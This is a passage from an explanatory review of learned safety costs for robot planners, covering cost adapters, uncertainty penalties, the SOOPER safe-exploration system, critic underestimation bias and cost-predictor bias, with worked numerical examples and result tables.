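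They froze an image encoder and a world model, and added a small network, called an adapter, that transforms latent states before the planner compares them with the goal. At first the adapter changes nothing. The planner attempts the task from starting points close to the goal, where it usually succeeds. Later moments in a successful run should generally be closer to the goal than earlier ones, so training penalises the adapter whenever it gives a later moment too high a cost:

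penalty = max(0, margin + cost of later state − cost of earlier state)

With a margin of 1, an earlier cost of 5 and a later cost of 6, the penalty is 2. If training lowers the later cost to 3, the penalty disappears. With the improved cost, the planner then starts from slightly further away, collects more runs and repeats the process. The researchers removed loops from the recorded routes because a run that doubles back breaks the assumption that later states are closer to the goal. They also used failed runs for training, ranking the states in them by how close they were to successful routes.

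The method needed 6,121 attempts in DotWall, a two-room task like those that Singh and Tian and colleagues used, and 632 in PointMaze, a U-shaped corridor. The tests used 50 start-goal pairs in each environment, with goals the adapter had not trained on.

| Test cases | Original cost | Adapted cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DotWall, all | 54% | 98% |
| DotWall, goal in the same room | 84% | 100% |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 24% | 96% |
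| PointMaze, all | 82% | 96% |
| PointMaze, goal nearby | 100% | 100% |
| PointMaze, goal around the central wall | 64% | 92% |

Nearly all the improvement came where the original cost was weak, and in DotWall the planner lost none of its earlier successes. The adapter also partly carried over to four new positions of the wall and door. Of two random positions in the arena, the one with the shorter route to the goal got the lower score 71.9% of the time under the original cost and 85.8% of the time under the adapted cost. This tested only the cost, on encoded images, so it doesn't show how well a planner would have done in the new layouts.

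Mylonas and Spyropoulos widened a task cost, but a guardrail cost is harder to widen this way. Their method needs a success or failure signal for each run. A guardrail would need a signal for whether each run caused harm, and a robot may be able to get that signal only by causing harm. About 400 of the DotWall attempts failed, which was harmless in simulation, but even a few failures with a real stove would be too many. People could label imagined runs instead, starting with scenes close to those the guardrail already scores accurately, but none of these studies tested that combination.

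The number of starting points also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 20 positions along each axis has 400 starting points in two dimensions and 64 million in six, and it takes roughly six dimensions to describe the position and orientation of a robot's hand. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this problem and leave larger tasks to future work.

### Measuring unfamiliarity against the cost's own labels

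However far designers extend a guardrail cost, the planner can reach states beyond it. A cautious design adds a penalty wherever the cost has little evidence:

cautious cost = predicted cost + β × uncertainty about the cost

The uncertainty has to come from the cost's training data. Suppose a component's uncertainty about a type of state is 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of similar examples it has learned from. This is the standard Bayesian result for estimating an average when the prior and the noise both have variance 1. The household robot might then have the following figures.

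| What happens to the towel | World model's examples | Cost's labelled examples | World model's uncertainty | Cost's uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves through clear air | 9,999 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Burns in a flame | 2,499 | 24 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Scorches on a hotplate | 2,499 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Slides over a cold worktop | 2,499 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |

Suppose the detour through clear air has a task cost of 3 and the shortcut across the hotplate has a task cost of 1. The guardrail cost predicts zero for both, which is wrong for the shortcut. The designers then add a penalty of 5 times the uncertainty. If they use the world model's uncertainty, the totals are 3.05 for the detour and 1.1 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut and scorches the towel. If they use the guardrail cost's uncertainty, the totals are 3.5 for the detour and 6 for the shortcut, so the robot takes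 the detour.

The monitor that Seo and colleagues built also measures the world model's uncertainty, so it would stay silent about the hotplate.

The last row shows a drawback. A cold worktop is harmless, but it has no labels either, so a shortcut across it also has a cost of 6 and the robot takes a needless detour. Adding more unlabelled video of worktops doesn't change this. If people label 24 clips of towels on worktops as safe, the uncertainty falls to 0.2, the shortcut's cost falls to 2, and the robot takes the shortcut.

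Real networks don't count similar examples, so engineers usually estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks. That estimate can fail the way the ensemble did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. If every network has learned to detect flames, they will all score the hotplate as harmless, so the penalty will be close to zero.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete version of a cost with its own uncertainty. Its system, SOOPER, improves a robot's behaviour while staying within a safety budget. It starts with a conservative policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the total reaches the budget, SOOPER switches to the conservative policy.

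Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4 of it. If the pessimistic estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the conservative policy chooses the action instead. SOOPER's estimate includes a penalty for uncertain predictions, so the calculation accounts for everything the world model is unsure about.

The main proof assumes that the system has access to the true cost of every state and action. An appendix extends it to a learned cost, using the formula for the cautious cost above and a separate penalty for uncertainty about the next state. Under the appendix's assumptions, the system stays within budget in every episode with high probability. One assumption is that the cost's uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the true cost differs from the predicted cost by at most β times the uncertainty at every state and action. In the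 towel example, a penalty of 5 is large enough if a scorched towel has a true cost of 5, but not if it has a true cost of 20, and the designers can't determine which is right from data without hotplates.

Wendl and colleagues tested the system on simulated robots and on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres. In five runs with the real car, the system stayed within the safety limit throughout training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy.

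As the system collected data, its uncertainty fell and it handed over to the conservative policy less often. On a simulated pole-balancing task, increasing the pessimism kept the system within its limit more consistently but modestly reduced its rewards.

These experiments don't test a coverage gap, because the system learned its world model and its cost together from the same recorded steps. Each step came with its true cost, which for the race car was a formula based on collisions, speed and leaving the track. A household robot that watches a million hours of unlabelled video and learns its guardrail from a few thousand labelled clips would need the separate cost penalty much more. The guarantee covers the average total cost of an episode, so it permits an occasional severe accident.

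### Why cost estimates come out too low

An agent can underestimate the cost even of hazards it has already encountered. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, traced part of the problem to how critics learn. A critic estimates the cost of a state partly from the cost of the best action available in the next state. If its estimates contain random errors, the action with the lowest estimated cost is often one whose cost it has underestimated.

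Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the other, so it averages 9. With ten actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 8. The critic then uses these low figures to estimate the costs of earlier states, so those estimates also end up too low.

Gao and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 real episodes. Two standard methods consistently underestimated costs in several environments. The agents had no world model, so its prediction errors could not have caused the underestimates.

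Their remedy stores unsafe states in a memory and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The similarity between the current state and a stored one is

similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

and the extra cost grows with the square root of the total similarity to the ten nearest stored states. If all ten are identical to the current state, the square root is about 3.2. If all ten are a distance of 1 away, it is about 0.1. The system also adjusts the weight of this extra cost to keep the estimates from becoming too high.

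In eight simulated tasks, the method reduced violations of the safety limit while earning rewards similar to or better than those of earlier methods. But it makes the agent cautious near dangers already in its memory, which is nearly the opposite of caution about unfamiliar states. A hotplate that resembles nothing in the memory gets almost no extra cost. The memory also stores only states for which the environment has returned a cost, so it never includes hazards that the cost doesn't cover.

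Gao and colleagues tested whether general caution would have worked as well by replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 for every state. Rewards fell, and a fixed cost of 5 led to more violations than a fixed cost of 3, probably because a uniform increase doesn't help the agent distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. The cautious cost for the towel robot avoids this problem only if its uncertainty is higher in the states that lack labels.

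### Measuring a cost predictor's bias while the world model learns

A guardrail cost may no longer be accurate after the world model learns from new data. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (October 2026), Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of simulated agents using a world model that also predicts a safety cost, and measured the cost predictor repeatedly during training. After each real episode, the system updates the world model and the cost predictor together, then trains the agents on imagined episodes.

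In one set of tasks, several agents control the joints of a running robot, and the cost counts the steps on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. The cost predictor's average bias was at most 0.004 per step, which adds up to about 0.05 over the 14 steps that the system simulates ahead. The allowance was about 0.33. On one robot, the cost was zero for the first 400,000 steps because the agents had not yet learned to run fast. When the robot began to break the limit, the predicted cost rose along with the real one. Retraining kept the predictor up to date here because every step came with a correct label.

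The agents still incurred more cost than the imagined episodes predicted. To explain why, Shmueli and Shperberg proved that the difference splits exactly into two parts:

real cost − imagined cost = sum over steps of (bias in the predicted cost + effect of wrongly predicted next states)

with later steps counting slightly less. The first part corresponds to errors in the score and the second to prediction errors, so the formula shows how the two kinds of failure contribute to the same gap. Both parts are averages, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

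The table shows results for a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight soldiers, where the cost counts lost units, and for one of the running robots. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| | StarCraft battle | Running robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cost over 14 steps | 1.083 | 0.056 |
| Imagined cost over 14 steps | 0.728 | 0.037 |
| Shortfall | 33% | 35% |
| Bias in the predicted cost, per step | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

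The imagined cost was too low in 17 of 18 runs with various settings. In the StarCraft battle, bias in the predicted cost accounts for only about 1% of the shortfall, and separate estimates suggest that wrongly predicted next states account for much of the rest. The robot's result is less certain because the shortfall ranged from 4% to 68% across its three runs.

A predictor can have a small average bias and still fail to identify dangerous steps. Suppose the team loses one unit on 83 of every 1,000 steps. A predictor that outputs 0.083 on every step has no average bias, but it doesn't distinguish fatal steps from harmless ones. The real predictor must be better than that, because agents that gave its estimates the same weight as reward had an average cost of 1.75 per battle, compared with 5.28 for agents that ignored cost. But Shmueli and Shperberg have not measured how often it predicts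 the steps on which a unit is lost, which is the most important figure for a guardrail.

Giving the cost more weight doesn't help if the cost predictor can't distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones. The system raises the weight automatically when the measured cost exceeds the limit. In a simple problem that Shmueli and Shperberg describe, the weight rises indefinitely while the agent keeps acting unsafely, because the predicted cost is the same for the safe and unsafe actions. Too much weight can also do harm when the predictor works. At five times the weight that produced the cost of 1.75, the agents avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the maximum cost of 8, because the cost also counts surviving units if the enemy is still alive at the end.

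This predictor was kept up to date using a cost measured at every step, which a guardrail with few labels doesn't have. The guardrail's designers could instead keep a fixed set of labelled clips, re-encode them after each change to the world model and count the missed hazards of each kind. If the guardrail cost catches all of 300 independent hotplate clips, its miss rate on such clips is probably below 1%. The designers would also need to run this test on imagined states, because Singh found that a cost that is accurate on real states can be much less accurate on imagined ones.
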